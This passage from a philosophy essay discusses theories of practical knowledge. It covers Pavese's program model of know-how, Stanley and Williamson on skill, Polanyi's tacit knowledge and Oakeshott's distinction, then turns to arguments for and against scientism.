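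Glick's last comparison is a parody in which someone claims that knowing George Bush is just knowing that George Bush exists, under a special mode of presentation available only to people who have met him or had similar contact with him. This would not show that knowing a person is knowledge of a fact, because "special mode of presentation" is only a name for whatever the facts left out. An intellectualist therefore needs to explain what makes a mode of presentation practical without just saying that it is the one skilled people have.

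### Programs for a swimmer

Pavese tried to supply this explanation in *Practical Senses* (2015), starting from Gottlob Frege's notion of a sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name Venus but present it in different ways, so they differ in sense. Pavese noticed that computer programs relate to tasks in a similar way, since two programs can carry out the same task by different steps. A program is also practical, because it breaks a task down into operations the machine can already perform.

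Suppose that two machines have to multiply 6 by 4. One has a circuit for multiplication, so its program needs only the instruction "Multiply 6 by 4". The other can store numbers, add them, subtract 1, and check whether a number is 0. Its program could be:

1. Set the total to 0 and the counter to 4.
2. Add 6 to the total and subtract 1 from the counter.
3. If the counter is above 0, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

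The total goes from 0 to 6, 12, 18 and 24, while the counter goes from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0. The simpler machine has now multiplied 6 by 4, although multiplication is not one of its basic operations. It couldn't run the other machine's program. Although "Multiply 6 by 4" is a correct instruction for getting 24, this machine can't execute it.

The learner at the pool is like the simpler machine with the wrong program. "Swim like that" is a correct instruction, but she can't follow it, and nobody has broken it down into ones she can. A swimmer represents the same way of swimming through instructions she can carry out and combine. For Pavese, to grasp a way of swimming practically is to represent it like this.

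The idea is less strange than it sounds, because we already think concepts give people abilities. Pavese (2016) writes in *Featured Philosop-her* that the concept of red enables somebody to tell red from other colours, and suggests that there are also practical concepts, which explain skills.

Pavese's model also helps explain how people improve through practice. *Practical Representation* compares people's motor systems to electronic keyboards. One keyboard needs four key presses to play a four-note tune, while another has a button that plays the whole tune. Psychologists have found that practice can turn a sequence of movements into a single unit, a process they call chunking. The violinist who plays the same scale better after a month may therefore have acquired a new program for it. Intellectualists can then better answer Ryle's question about what she has learned by saying that she now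 represents the same notes in a different way.

A sceptic may doubt that programs in the muscles and nerves represent anything. Pulling a rifle's trigger sets off a chain of causes that ends in a shot, and we can explain this without saying that the trigger represents shooting. Pavese replies by citing the disorder ideomotor apraxia. Patients who have it are not paralysed, and they can explain how to do a task such as brushing their teeth. But when a doctor asks them to pretend to brush their teeth, they make the wrong movements. The same patients may pick up a telephone without difficulty when it rings. Their mistaken movements are not random, so the movements seem to come from a motor command for a task other than the one the patients intended. Pavese argues that a command that can be wrong in this way represents something.

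This is good evidence that motor commands have content, but commands such as "Add 6 to the total" can't be true or false. Pavese can answer that the program is only the way in which the swimmer thinks of her stroke, and that the fact she knows is still that this is a way for her to swim. But then the program, rather than the fact, explains most of why she stays afloat.

Mosdell, in *Modeling Practical Thinking*, thinks that Pavese's model explains only some of the things we know how to do. He likens it to Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, which explained the light that hydrogen gives off but got the shape of the orbits wrong. The reviewer of Stanley's book had already doubted that people follow anything like a program when they play football, hike through unfamiliar country or bring up children, and remarked that experience "doesn't yield an algorithm for action".

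Whether Pavese escapes the smuggling charge depends on whether the basic operations themselves require know-how. The reviewer gives the example of ringing a doorbell. You know that you can ring it by pressing the button, and that you can press the button by pushing with your finger. But there may be no further method by which you push with your finger. If you nevertheless *know how* to push with your finger, some know-how does not consist in grasping a program, and Koethe was right. If pushing with your finger is a bare ability, like raising an arm in Miller's example, the model isn't circular, and it explains complicated know-how in terms of facts and simple abilities. But that concedes that know-how requires ability, which Stanley and Williamson denied. On Pavese's model, anyone who grasps a task practically has the ability to do it, at least in the sense in which a fiddler who has lost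 his arms keeps the ability to play.

### What the learner could do

Stanley also suggested a way to answer the example of the learner without appealing to practical modes of presentation. "You could swim that way" may mean that you could do it after some training, or that you could do it in your present physical state. The learner knows only that she could swim that way after training. To know how to swim, she would have to know that she could do it in her present state, which isn't true.

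The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample that it credits to Glick. A skilled swimmer loses her memory and forgets how to swim, though her body has not changed. Somebody shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and says, "That is how you can swim in your present physical state." She believes this, and it is true, but she still doesn't know how to swim and would drown.

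Stanley could reply that her physical state has changed, since people store memories in their brains. If the memory loss has left her unable to swim, then she can't swim that way in her present state, and what the person told her is false. But on this reply, "I can swim that way in my present state" is true only of people who already have the skill. The skill would make the fact true, so her knowing the fact could not explain the skill.

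Glick also objects to Stanley's claim about language. Suppose Hannah can't ride a bicycle and is watching someone who can. "Hannah knows that that is how to ride a bicycle" may be true, while "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" is false. Both sentences contain the words "how to ride a bicycle", and neither contains "could". Stanley would have to explain why the same words are about Hannah's present state in one sentence and not in the other.

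### Doing things on purpose

Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, says that the best case for intellectualism begins with the difference between being able to do something and being able to do it *intentionally*, rather than with facts about language. David Carr imagined somebody who can make a series of movements that happens to spell out Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore, the system of signalling with flags. If he doesn't realise this, he can't perform the poem in semaphore on purpose, and it seems wrong to say that he knows how to.

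Pavese's argument has three steps:

1. If you know how to do something, you are able to do it intentionally.
2. To do something intentionally, you need a plan, which includes a belief about how to do it.
3. This belief has to be knowledge, because an action that succeeds by luck is not intentional.

The first step is fairly uncontroversial, and many philosophers of action accept the second. John Gibbons supported the third with examples. Somebody who buys a winning lottery ticket does not win the lottery intentionally, and somebody who defuses a bomb by cutting a wire at random does not defuse it intentionally. Gibbons argued that this is because neither could have known that what he was doing was a way to succeed. Cath and Setiya disagree. Whether a lucky true belief can be enough for know-how is a separate dispute.

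Setiya attacked the second step. Suppose an injury paralysed a man's hand. The hand has since healed, but he doesn't believe it has. He tries to clench his fist and succeeds. He has clenched it intentionally without believing that he could.

Pavese mentions two replies. The first is that the man presumably thought there was some chance of success, or he wouldn't have tried, and perhaps he *knew* that there was some chance. The second is that clenching a fist has to play a part in people's plans, and nobody can plan to knock on a door with a fist he believes he can't clench. The first reply technically preserves the argument. But if the man knows how to clench his fist, his know-how seems to consist of more than knowing that there is some chance his hand will close. Intellectualism has most trouble with the simplest actions, as it did with the finger on the doorbell.

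Intellectualists have a stronger case for complicated actions. It is hard to see how anybody could intentionally bake a soufflé without some true beliefs about how to do it. But even if all three steps are right, they show only that know-how *requires* knowledge of facts. Löwenstein could accept this, because he thinks that know-how consists of ability, understanding and knowledge of facts together. Intellectualists must also claim that knowledge of facts is enough, which again raises the problem of the learner at the pool.

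### Understanding a way

John Bengson and Marc Moffett call themselves intellectualists, but they deny that know-how is knowledge of a fact. On their view, someone who knows how to swim understands a *way* of swimming, and a way is not true or false. Their theory is not intellectualist by the definition used so far, though it still treats know-how as a kind of understanding rather than mere ability.

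They point out that "Michael knows how to swim" and "Michael knows a way to swim" seem interchangeable. The reviewer of Stanley's book adds that we can say "Michael knows four ways to swim", which doesn't sound like a report of his answer to a question. Pavese replies that the proposal doesn't fit the verb "learn". "Marco knows the capital of Italy" can mean that he knows the city of Rome, but "Marco learned the capital of Italy" can only mean that he learned which city it is. People learn how to swim, so "how to swim" probably doesn't name something they get to know in the way Marco might get to know Rome.

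Pavese also argues that understanding is not enough. In one example, Miriam, who has been blind from birth and is brilliant with numbers, has never heard of chess. She learns some algebraic rules that happen to translate the rules of chess. Later she gains her sight, sees a chessboard, and works out two ways of applying her rules to the pieces. One gives chess, and the other gives a game in which the king and queen have swapped roles. She understands both sets of rules perfectly, but she can't play chess intentionally until she learns one more fact, namely which of the two games is chess.

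This is a strong argument that knowing how to play chess involves knowing a fact. But it depends on chess having rules that a person can mistake for other rules, and floating on one's back doesn't obviously have such rules.

Waights Hickman in 2019 and Cath in 2020 argued that intellectualists can do without practical modes of presentation if they accept that there are distinctively practical ways of *knowing* a fact. The learner and the swimmer can then think of the swimmer's stroke in the same way and know the same fact about it, but only the swimmer knows it practically. This avoids the awkward claim that Fred should think about his ears differently. But intellectualists still have to explain what makes the swimmer's way of knowing practical, and the obvious answer is that she can swim.

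Habgood-Coote goes furthest towards Ryle. He agrees with intellectualists that know-how involves answers to the question "How do I do this?", but he thinks it is an *ability* to produce the answers while acting. Bilal, who knows how to spell "dog", has the answer stored. Elsa, who knows how to calm people down, probably doesn't have one method that works for everyone, so she finds out what will calm each person when she meets them. Someone who has read a book about skiing may be able to answer the question at home, but a skier can answer it on the slope and keeps answering it as the snow changes. The skier doesn't need to be able to put any of these answers into words.

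### A disposition to know

By 2017, Stanley and Williamson had themselves moved towards a view like this, though about skill in general rather than know-how. In *Skill*, they say that to be skilled at something is to be disposed to form the knowledge needed to guide one in doing it. On this view, a skilled tennis player comes to know, as each serve arrives, where it will land and where her racket should go, rather than relying on a single fact about how to return serves.

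They developed this account partly to answer Hubert Dreyfus's objection that experts cope too well with unfamiliar situations to be acting on knowledge of facts. A surgeon who meets an unexpected complication may have to adjust her scalpel in a way that no journal describes. If her skill were a store of general facts, it would be hard to explain how she does this. But if it is a disposition to form new knowledge, we should expect her to know different things in different operations. A good conversationalist likewise knows at one moment that she should speak, and a minute later that she should stop.

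Research on sport supports part of this account. A cricket ball can reach a batsman at up to 160 kilometres an hour, and it may change direction when it bounces. Good batsmen therefore use information from before the bowler releases the ball, especially the final movements of the bowler's arm and hand. Novice, skilled and elite players differ in how they pick up this information, and researchers have found similar differences in tennis and squash. Stanley and Williamson think it natural to say that the expert *knows* early where the ball is going.

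On their account, a skill shows directly in knowledge and indirectly in the actions that the knowledge guides. This explains why a player can use her skill to lose. Only a very good tennis player can lose on purpose while appearing to try to win. Her skill gives her knowledge of where the ball should go, and she can use that knowledge as she likes.

Stanley and Williamson say that skill is just a disposition, like fragility. If it were a skill at acquiring knowledge, another regress would start. Ryle also thought that skills were dispositions, so the disagreement has become much narrower. Ryle takes them to be dispositions to act well in indefinitely many ways, while Stanley and Williamson take them to be dispositions to know, which lead to good action because the knowledge guides it.

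This account fits skill in noticing things better than it fits skill in moving. Stanley and Williamson don't count strength or speed as part of skill, which seems right, because a strong man may win a boxing match without being a skilled boxer. But suppose two equally strong and quick fielders know at the same moment where a ball will come down and when to jump for it. One usually catches it, and the other usually fumbles. The better fielder seems more skilled, so on the 2017 account he must be disposed to know something the other does not. Perhaps he knows, as the ball arrives, that *this* is how to close his hand. He could tell his teammate what he knows only by catching the ball again and saying "like this".

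## Polanyi: we know things we cannot tell

The fielder who can only say "like this" knows something he can't put into words for his teammate. Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) thought that everyone with a skill is in this position, and ultimately everyone who knows anything. He qualified as a physician and became a leading physical chemist before he turned to philosophy, and he thought philosophers had misunderstood what people do in laboratories. In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi (1958) argued that the skill of the knower is a necessary part of even the exact sciences. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) is a shorter account of the theory, published in a physics journal.

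Polanyi starts with people like Anna, who can ride a bicycle but can't explain how. He argues that riding consists of many small muscular acts, and that it would be odd to say a cyclist knows how to ride but not how to coordinate them. So she must also know how to perform these acts, although she can't say what they are. Polanyi calls this kind of knowledge tacit.

### Relying on and attending to

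To explain why she can't say what they are, Polanyi distinguishes two kinds of awareness. We have focal awareness of whatever we are attending to, and subsidiary awareness of the things we rely on to attend to it.

Someone who uses a stick to find his way blindfolded for the first time feels it jerk against his hand. With practice, he begins to feel its far end knocking against things. The stick still presses on his palm, but he now relies on that pressure to attend to what the stick touches, such as a kerb. In the same way, a rower feels the blade of the oar in the water rather than the handle in his hands.

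Words work like this too. If you say "table" twenty times and attend to the sound and the movements of your lips and tongue, the meaning gradually disappears. Polanyi compares a word in ordinary use to a telescope, which blocks our view if we look at it instead of through it.

Subsidiary awareness can be conscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of his whole body, though he couldn't state the principles by which he keeps his balance. At the other extreme, Polanyi cites an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle so slightly that they couldn't feel the twitch.

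Recognising a face involves the same two kinds of awareness. Any description of a friend would fit millions of other people, yet we can pick the friend out at a glance. Witnesses could assemble a likeness from a British police file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the likeness was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking.

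Polanyi believed that attending to the parts of a skill disrupts it. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball, and in Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself. The 1962 article contains a logical argument for this:

1. To perform a skill, you must rely on its parts while you attend to the whole.
2. If you attend to a part exclusively for its own sake, you are not relying on it.
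3. You can't rely on something and not rely on it at the same time.

So if you attended exclusively to the parts, you would have to stop performing. This is hard to deny, but it applies only to exclusive attention. A violinist can watch her bow arm in a mirror while she plays, and Polanyi admitted that the loss of meaning is hardly ever complete. We would need experiments to find out how much a little attention to the parts disturbs a performance. Besides, even if Anna could not attend to her movements while riding, she might still be able to describe them afterwards.

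### Motion studies and teaching

An obvious objection is that we can find out what a cyclist does by filming her and analysing her movements. Polanyi accepts that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts, and that this may help in training. But the cyclist knew how to perform those acts before anybody studied them, and she couldn't tell anyone what they were. He adds that motion studies are always incomplete, because a learner who can perform the fragments of a skill must still discover the knack of putting them together.

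Polanyi argues that successfully teaching a skill doesn't show that the teacher can put it fully into words. The pupil has to make an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and in succeeding he discovers something that the teacher could not tell him. The London School of Economics guide *Tacit Knowledge* quotes *Personal Knowledge* on how an apprentice learns by watching and imitating the master, unconsciously picking up rules that the master himself doesn't know explicitly. An art that nobody practises for a generation is therefore lost.

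Polanyi is right that the pupil must contribute something, but his reply uses "tell" in an unusually demanding sense. If you ask me where the station is and I say that it is behind the cathedral, I have told you, even though you had to understand my answer. If telling means passing on knowledge without any effort by the listener, then we cannot tell anyone anything, and skill is no different in this respect from the location of a station.

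### Explicit knowledge and its tacit roots

Polanyi welcomed that conclusion. In the 1966 article, he wrote that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". A statement is useless to people who don't understand it, and their understanding can't consist only of further statements, because they would have to understand those too. This resembles Ryle's point that a person needs to know how to use a maxim.

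Polanyi took several of his examples from education. A medical student who has memorised the symptoms of many diseases can't use what she knows until she learns to recognise them at the bedside, and students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. If you learn a driving manual by heart without ever having seen a car, you first have to match the illustrations to the parts, and then try to do what the text describes at the wheel. As you improve, the text recedes to the back of your mind.

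Polanyi applied the same reasoning to mathematical physics. Even if a set of formulas could answer every question about what we experience, somebody would still have to notice something worth asking about, decide which quantities in the world the symbols stand for, and understand the answer. A theory meant to include all this would be like a tool that included its own user. He concluded that the ideal of putting all knowledge into mathematical form, which he thought scientists had pursued since the eighteenth century, was "logically absurd".

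### A scientist's case against impersonal science

If this is right, nobody can do science just by following a method. Polanyi held that no rules explain how a scientist finds a good idea, and that there are no firm rules for verifying or refuting it afterwards. Scientists notice clues that seem significant and feel their way towards an answer, much as we make out a shape in a confusing picture. Some of this skill is perceptual. When Polanyi was writing, entomologists had named 800,000 species of insect, and he thought it took many years of professional practice to become an expert at classifying new specimens.

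Polanyi did not think that this made science a matter of taste. According to the publisher's summary, his earlier book *Science, Faith and Society* described science as a discipline that scientists impose on themselves to discover an impersonal truth. He held that their knowledge is personal, because it depends on their skill and commitment, but not subjective, because they are trying to find out about something that was there before they looked. LSE quotes him calling the analysis of things into their parts an "indispensable weapon against superstition". He also said that where scientists still depend on an expert's trained eye or palate, we may assume that nobody has managed to replace it with a measurement.

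Ray (2009), in *Rethinking Polanyi's Concept of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that only faith connects Polanyi's knower to a reality outside his own experience. Polanyi wrote that he wanted to hold firmly to what he believed although it might be false. Any sensible person should admit that their beliefs might be false. But two equally skilled and committed scientists may both feel that they are getting close to the truth when their theories are incompatible. To decide between the theories, they need something other than this feeling, usually an experiment or a measurement that others can check.

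Polanyi also rejected the idea that physics could in principle supply *all* knowledge. The mathematician Laplace had imagined a mind that knew the position, velocity and mass of every particle, and the forces between them, and could therefore calculate everything that would ever happen. Polanyi replied that nobody could discover from a list of atoms that they formed a frog. Steam engines raise a similar problem. They differ in size and material, but they have in common how they are meant to work. An engineer can say what counts as a breakdown, but nobody could work this out from the laws of physics, which hold equally for working and broken engines. Even if this argument succeeds, it limits only the narrow version of the claim about science, because engineering and physiology are sciences in the broad sense.

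### Oakeshott's cookery book

The English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott drew a similar distinction in his 1947 essay *Rationalism in Politics*. Technical knowledge can be formulated in rules, and people can learn much of it by heart. According to Falck's summary in *Romanticism in Politics*, the technique of driving is in driving manuals, the technique of cookery is in cookery books, and the technique of discovery is in the rules of scientific research. Practical knowledge exists only in use, and without it nobody could apply the rules. A recipe may be to fry the onions until they are soft, but an experienced cook knows when they are soft enough for the dish and what to do if they have begun to burn.

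Oakeshott thought that every activity, including science, involves both technical and practical knowledge, but that the people he called Rationalists recognise only the technical kind. He worried mainly about Rationalists in politics, who treat government as a series of engineering problems and replace a political tradition with an ideology, which is only an abridgement of it. McIntyre, in *The Critique of Scientism*, explains that for Oakeshott practice comes first, as people spoke languages long before anyone wrote a grammar. McIntyre also notices a gap in the argument, because Oakeshott's examples show that a cook needs practical knowledge but don't show that she needs a cookery book.

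This sounds very like Ryle, whose *The Concept of Mind* Oakeshott admired, although McIntyre thinks the two probably reached their distinctions independently. But the distinctions differ. Ryle's knowing that covers facts of every sort, while Oakeshott's examples of technical knowledge are mostly instructions, so the recipe and the cook's judgement are both part of knowing how to cook. Oakeshott also claimed that judgement *cannot* be specified in propositions, whereas Ryle's argument doesn't depend on whether a skill can be described. Ryle's stupid chess player might play just as badly after hearing a complete and perfect description of the clever player's skill.

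Polanyi also differs from Ryle in thinking that every act of knowing has a subsidiary and a focal part, whereas Ryle distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Ryle thought there was no further thing, the mind, behind a person's intelligent behaviour. Polanyi thought that we attend *from* the behaviour *to* a mind, and that identifying the two was like saying that the word "table" is a table. When Polanyi wrote that a skilled person follows rules that he does not know as such, he came close to the idea Ryle dismissed as a shuffle, that a good player knows the maxims implicitly. An intellectualist could welcome this, since tacit knowledge of a rule might be knowledge of a fact that the person can't state.

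Oakeshott reviewed *Personal Knowledge* when it came out and, as Ray reports, found it "disordered, repetitive, digressive and often obscure". Mitchell, in *Michael Polanyi and Michael Oakeshott*, traces the main disagreement between them to their views of reality. Polanyi was a realist who believed that scientists make contact with a world that exists independently of them, while Oakeshott was an idealist.

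### From "cannot tell" to "cannot be told"

Polanyi's slogan was that we can know more than we can tell. LSE distinguishes a weak reading, on which people can follow the rules of a skill without being able to state them, from a strong reading, on which nobody could state the rules even in principle. Most of the evidence supports only the weak reading.

Polanyi relied on an experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not say which syllables they were. So they had learned something they couldn't tell. But the experimenters, who had chosen the syllables, could have told them which ones at any time. Polanyi remarked that in such experiments people could easily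 observe the particulars once somebody had identified them.

Chick sexers, who sort day-old chicks into males and females, are another favourite example. Thornton, in *Tacit knowledge* (2020), reports that after four to six weeks of training they could sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy, and after years of practice over 1,000 an hour with 98 per cent accuracy. The theory behind the method was simple, and learners often used diagrams, which they later outgrew, so some writers are wrong to suggest that the sexers had no idea how they did it. They needed practice mainly because handling the chick changed its appearance, so they had to judge at once.

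*Personal Knowledge* contains a more ambitious argument, about surgeons. Suppose that all human bodies were identical, and that a student had memorised drawings of a thousand thin slices through one of them. Polanyi says that these drawings would completely determine where the organs are, but the student still wouldn't know how they are arranged. She would have to put the slices together in her imagination, and no drawing could do that for her. Thornton finds this puzzling. If the drawings and the information about how they fit together really fix the position of every organ, they seem to be an explicit statement of what the surgeon knows. Polanyi has a point that the student may be unable to find her way around the body, but this would be a limitation of the student, and it does not follow that the drawings leave out any fact about the body.

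The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1968 paper LSE discusses, argued that you can know how to do something without knowing the answer to the question "How does one do it?", but only if an answer exists, which a psychologist could perhaps find. He also argued that if a machine could simulate a person's behaviour, its program would state the rules that the person tacitly follows. That is less convincing, because similar results can have different causes. For example, taking apart a quartz watch would teach you little about how a mechanical one works.

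Polanyi's defenders need not accept the strong reading. Meek (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge*, points out that she can drive you to the airport while talking philosophy, and could also teach you to drive. On her interpretation, we can't put something into words *while* we are relying on it, but we may be able to at another time. This view is sensible, but it doesn't imply that there is anything nobody could describe.

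Management writers such as Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi have gone to the opposite extreme, claiming that companies can convert tacit knowledge into words or numbers that anyone can understand. Tsoukas replies that this ignores what is essentially inexpressible in tacit knowledge, and Ray objects that words and numbers can't replace the ability to use them. Ray is right, but a railway timetable can't replace the ability to read it either, and nobody thinks a timetable is inexpressible. To go further, we would have to separate the different reasons why people can't put their knowledge into words, as Collins later did in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*.

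### From skills to all knowledge

Polanyi's wider thesis, that all knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, depends partly on a claim about recognition. He could pick out his own macintosh among twenty others without being able to say how, and he thought that applying any word to a thing takes a similar skill. Thornton replies that this argument works only if we always recognise a thing by means of *other* features and can never attend to those features while we do it.

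Neither generalisation seems to be true in every case. We may recognise a macintosh by its sleeves and shoulders, but we need not recognise a colour by any further feature. Polanyi was willing to include even the traces in our brains among the things we tacitly know. But if that counts as knowledge, then Anna also knows how to make her nerves fire in the right order, and it is hard to see what she doesn't know about her own body. As for the second generalisation, a man may recognise his coat by attending carefully to the way the sleeve meets the shoulder, even if he knows no tailor's words for it and can't describe what he sees.

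Thornton thinks Wittgenstein offers a better argument. A teacher trains a pupil to add 2 repeatedly. The pupil does it correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, believing he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand any new explanation too. At some point the pupil must simply see how to go on without further explanation.

This partly supports Polanyi, because using any statement takes an ability that does not consist in accepting more statements. But a statement can be complete even if only a skilled reader can understand it. To understand the sentence "Ethanol boils at about 78 °C", you need to have learned to read and to know what a boiling point is, but the sentence states the whole fact.

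With Neil Gascoigne, Thornton therefore proposed a narrower account, on which tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that people can express only by demonstrating it in a particular situation, as the fielder does. According to *Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism* (2014), this excludes most of Polanyi's examples. Meek also objects that Polanyi never meant tacit knowing to be a separate kind of knowledge alongside explicit knowledge. Still, the narrower account is easier to defend, and it applies to laboratories as well as cricket pitches. A chemist who can show a student how to hold a pipette, but can't explain it on paper, has knowledge that no journal contains. Whether that knowledge comes from science depends on whether "science" means what scientists publish or everything they learn to do.

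## Science as the only source of knowledge

Polanyi thought that scientists depend on skills and judgement that no journal contains. You could agree with him and still think that science, including these skills, is the only way anyone finds anything out. Philosophers call this view scientism.

The word "scientism" is usually an insult. Critics have defined it as an exaggerated deference towards science, a description no one would apply to themselves. Moti Mizrahi (2025), in *For and Against Scientism*, objects that a definition like this makes scientism wrong before anyone has argued about it. Used neutrally, the word names a claim that might be true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientism*, gives a version about facts, saying that "when it comes to fact", science is "the only game in town".

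### Four versions

Hietanen, Turunen and colleagues (2020), in *How Not to Criticise Scientism*, classify these views by two questions. Is science the only source of knowledge (strong) or merely the best one (weak)? And does "science" mean the natural sciences alone (narrow), or the social sciences and humanities too (broad)? This gives four versions, and they name holders for each:

- Narrow and strong: only the natural sciences give us knowledge. Alexander Rosenberg writes that we can't rely on anything except scientific methods to give us knowledge, and that physics is the whole truth about reality.
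- Broad and strong: only the sciences give us knowledge, but they include subjects like economics and history. W. V. Quine held this view and counted philosophy as a science too. James Ladyman and Don Ross wrote that no institutions except those of science reliably filter claims to objective knowledge.
- Narrow and weak: the natural sciences are the best source of knowledge. Peter Atkins calls science the best procedure yet discovered for exposing fundamental truths, and Mizrahi defends a similar view.
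- Broad and weak: the sciences in the broad sense are the best source. Hietanen and colleagues put the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry here.

Not everyone clearly fits the version of scientism assigned to them. Ladyman told Hietanen and colleagues that he accepts none of the four. He thinks natural scientists can study anything that anyone can study, but that their methods need not be the best ones for it. Mizrahi says "science" in this debate usually covers psychology and sociology, so his version may be less narrow than its label suggests. Boudry's definition in *Scientism schmientism!* sounds strong rather than weak. He says there are no ways of knowing apart from those the sciences use, and he counts history and the humanities among the sciences.

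Rosenberg concludes from his version that nobody has free will, that there is no difference between right and wrong, and that history and literature are confused products of the brain's liking for stories. Critics still mostly attack this version. *Scientism: Its Nature and Challenges* (2026), for example, describes scientism as including the claim that only the method of the natural sciences is valid. Hietanen and colleagues complain that Rosenberg is the only well-known philosopher who clearly holds the narrow and strong version, and that other people say such things only in popular books. Popular books reach more readers than philosophy journals, so the view still deserves an answer, but an argument that refutes Rosenberg may not refute Quine or Boudry.

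### The case for science

The main evidence for scientism is what scientists have achieved. They have explained things nobody could explain before, their predictions often come true, and people use their results to cure diseases and build aircraft. Ladyman and his co-authors say that metaphysicians can claim no such success.

René van Woudenberg and colleagues answer that science could do better than everything else without being our only source of knowledge. Mizrahi agrees, but replies that the success of science is still strong evidence, though not proof, that it is the best source. This is a fair reply, but the evidence is stronger for some questions than for others. Astronomers predict eclipses better than astrologers predict careers, so we have good reason to prefer astronomers' methods where both have tried to predict something. Their success is weaker evidence about questions that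 no astronomer has tried to answer.

Mizrahi also argues that scientists publish more than scholars in other fields, and that other researchers cite them more. These numbers depend on how many people work in a field and how long its papers are. Hietanen and colleagues also point out that Marx, Aristotle, Plato and Freud are among the most cited authors in the world, which doesn't make them the most trustworthy.

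A better argument starts from the reason why science succeeds. Individual scientists make mistakes, but other scientists look for those mistakes and correct them, and then look for mistakes in the corrections. Rosenberg bases his own confidence on this habit rather than on any claim that scientists are infallible. Hietanen and colleagues turn it into an argument for strong scientism:

1. A source gives us knowledge only if it is reliable and we can check that it is.
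2. Science adopts whatever methods pass this check and drops those that fail.
3. So there is no source of knowledge outside science.

Premise 1 rules out intuition as a source of knowledge when the only way to check a claim is to consult the same person's intuition again. It also rules out divine revelation, because we can study what people say God revealed to them, but not whether it came from God.

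Philosophers who think a reliable process is enough to make a belief knowledge would reject premise 1, since an untested source might then give us knowledge without our being able to tell. Defenders of scientism can answer that a source we can't check is useless to us, because we couldn't choose between it and a rival that contradicts it. That is a good reason to ignore such sources in practice, but it doesn't show that they never give anyone knowledge.

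The third argument is that careful people outside laboratories already think like scientists. Suppose a plumber finds a puddle under a sink. The water could come from the supply pipe, which is always under pressure, or from the waste pipe, which carries water only when the basin empties. He dries both pipes and waits. No water appears, so it probably isn't the supply pipe. Then he fills the basin and pulls the plug, and water runs out of a joint in the waste pipe.

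Boudry, who credits the example to the biologist Jerry Coyne, says that this plumber makes observations, tests hypotheses and draws logical inferences, as a scientist does. The difference is that his problem is simple enough to solve alone and too local to interest a journal. Quine thought that the only substantial difference between scientists and everybody else was that scientists are more careful. If so, the plumber's knowing where the leak is doesn't count against scientism, since he found it by the same methods, but this argument doesn't cover his skill at tightening the joint.

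### Is scientism a scientific finding?

Critics often say that scientism refutes itself. The philosophers Rik Peels and Jeroen de Ridder have both argued along these lines, and Hietanen and colleagues state the argument like this:

1. It is rational to accept scientism only if scientific research, and nothing else, justifies it.
2. Scientific research doesn't justify scientism, and it can't.
3. So it is not rational to accept scientism.

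Premise 1 applies only to strong scientism. If science is merely the best source of knowledge, there are other sources, and common sense may be good enough to show that science is the best of them.

Defenders of strong scientism have to reject premise 2. Peels thinks that no one could discover by experiment that scientism is true, or deduce it from the axioms of mathematics. But researchers could compare scientific methods with others by checking, for instance, how often each leads to successful action or how well its results fit together. If the scientific methods always did better, this would be evidence for scientism. Mizrahi adds that there is nothing wrong with using scientific evidence to show the value of scientific evidence. Logicians can't prove a rule of inference without using rules of inference, and few people think this makes logic incoherent.

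These replies show that scientism doesn't contradict itself, but the comparison they describe would establish less than strong scientism. Researchers can compare two methods only on questions to which both apply, so they can't show that scientists do better on questions that scientists have no way of addressing. Hietanen and colleagues answer that critics must first show that we have knowledge on such questions. They also admit that if the evidence isn't in yet, people should accept scientism only as a working hypothesis, which is a much weaker position than Rosenberg's or Quine's.

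Rosenberg has a further problem, because the record of scientific success is history, which he thinks is confused storytelling. He could reply that counting correct predictions is not telling a story, but finding out what past scientists predicted requires reading old documents, as historians do.

Ladyman avoids the objection by treating scientism as a stance. A stance includes attitudes, values and goals, and is more like a strategy for forming beliefs than a claim about the world. A strategy can't be false, so it can't refute itself. But adopting the strategy of listening only to scientists doesn't by itself give anyone else a reason to think there is nothing to learn elsewhere.

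### Perception, memory and logic

Scientists have to see their instruments, remember yesterday's results and reason about them. Peels argues that scientism is self-refuting for this reason too, and Hietanen and colleagues set out the objection as a dilemma. If perception, memory and reasoning don't give us knowledge, then science doesn't either, because it depends on them. If they do, then science is not the only source. Some critics add that scientists must assume that there is an external world, which no experiment could establish.

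Hietanen and colleagues reply that scientists needn't assume anything about an external world. They can start by hoping there are some regularities, and then look for them. If there were none, the search would fail.

Hietanen and colleagues reply that scientists improve on the perceptions they start with. De Ridder had said that if you put garbage in, you get garbage out, and they answer that a treatment plant takes in sewage and turns out drinking water. The history of temperature measurement is a good example. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. But if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. A thermometer gives one reading, so we now use it to correct our sense of touch, which first led us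 to trust it.

Boudry argues that critics who look for something underneath science commit a "foundationalist fallacy". They think of knowledge as a building that will collapse unless it stands on something solid, but then we can ask what the foundation stands on, and so on forever. He prefers Susan Haack's comparison of knowledge to a crossword. No single answer supports all the others. You can start anywhere, pencil in an answer, and rub it out if the words that cross it don't fit.

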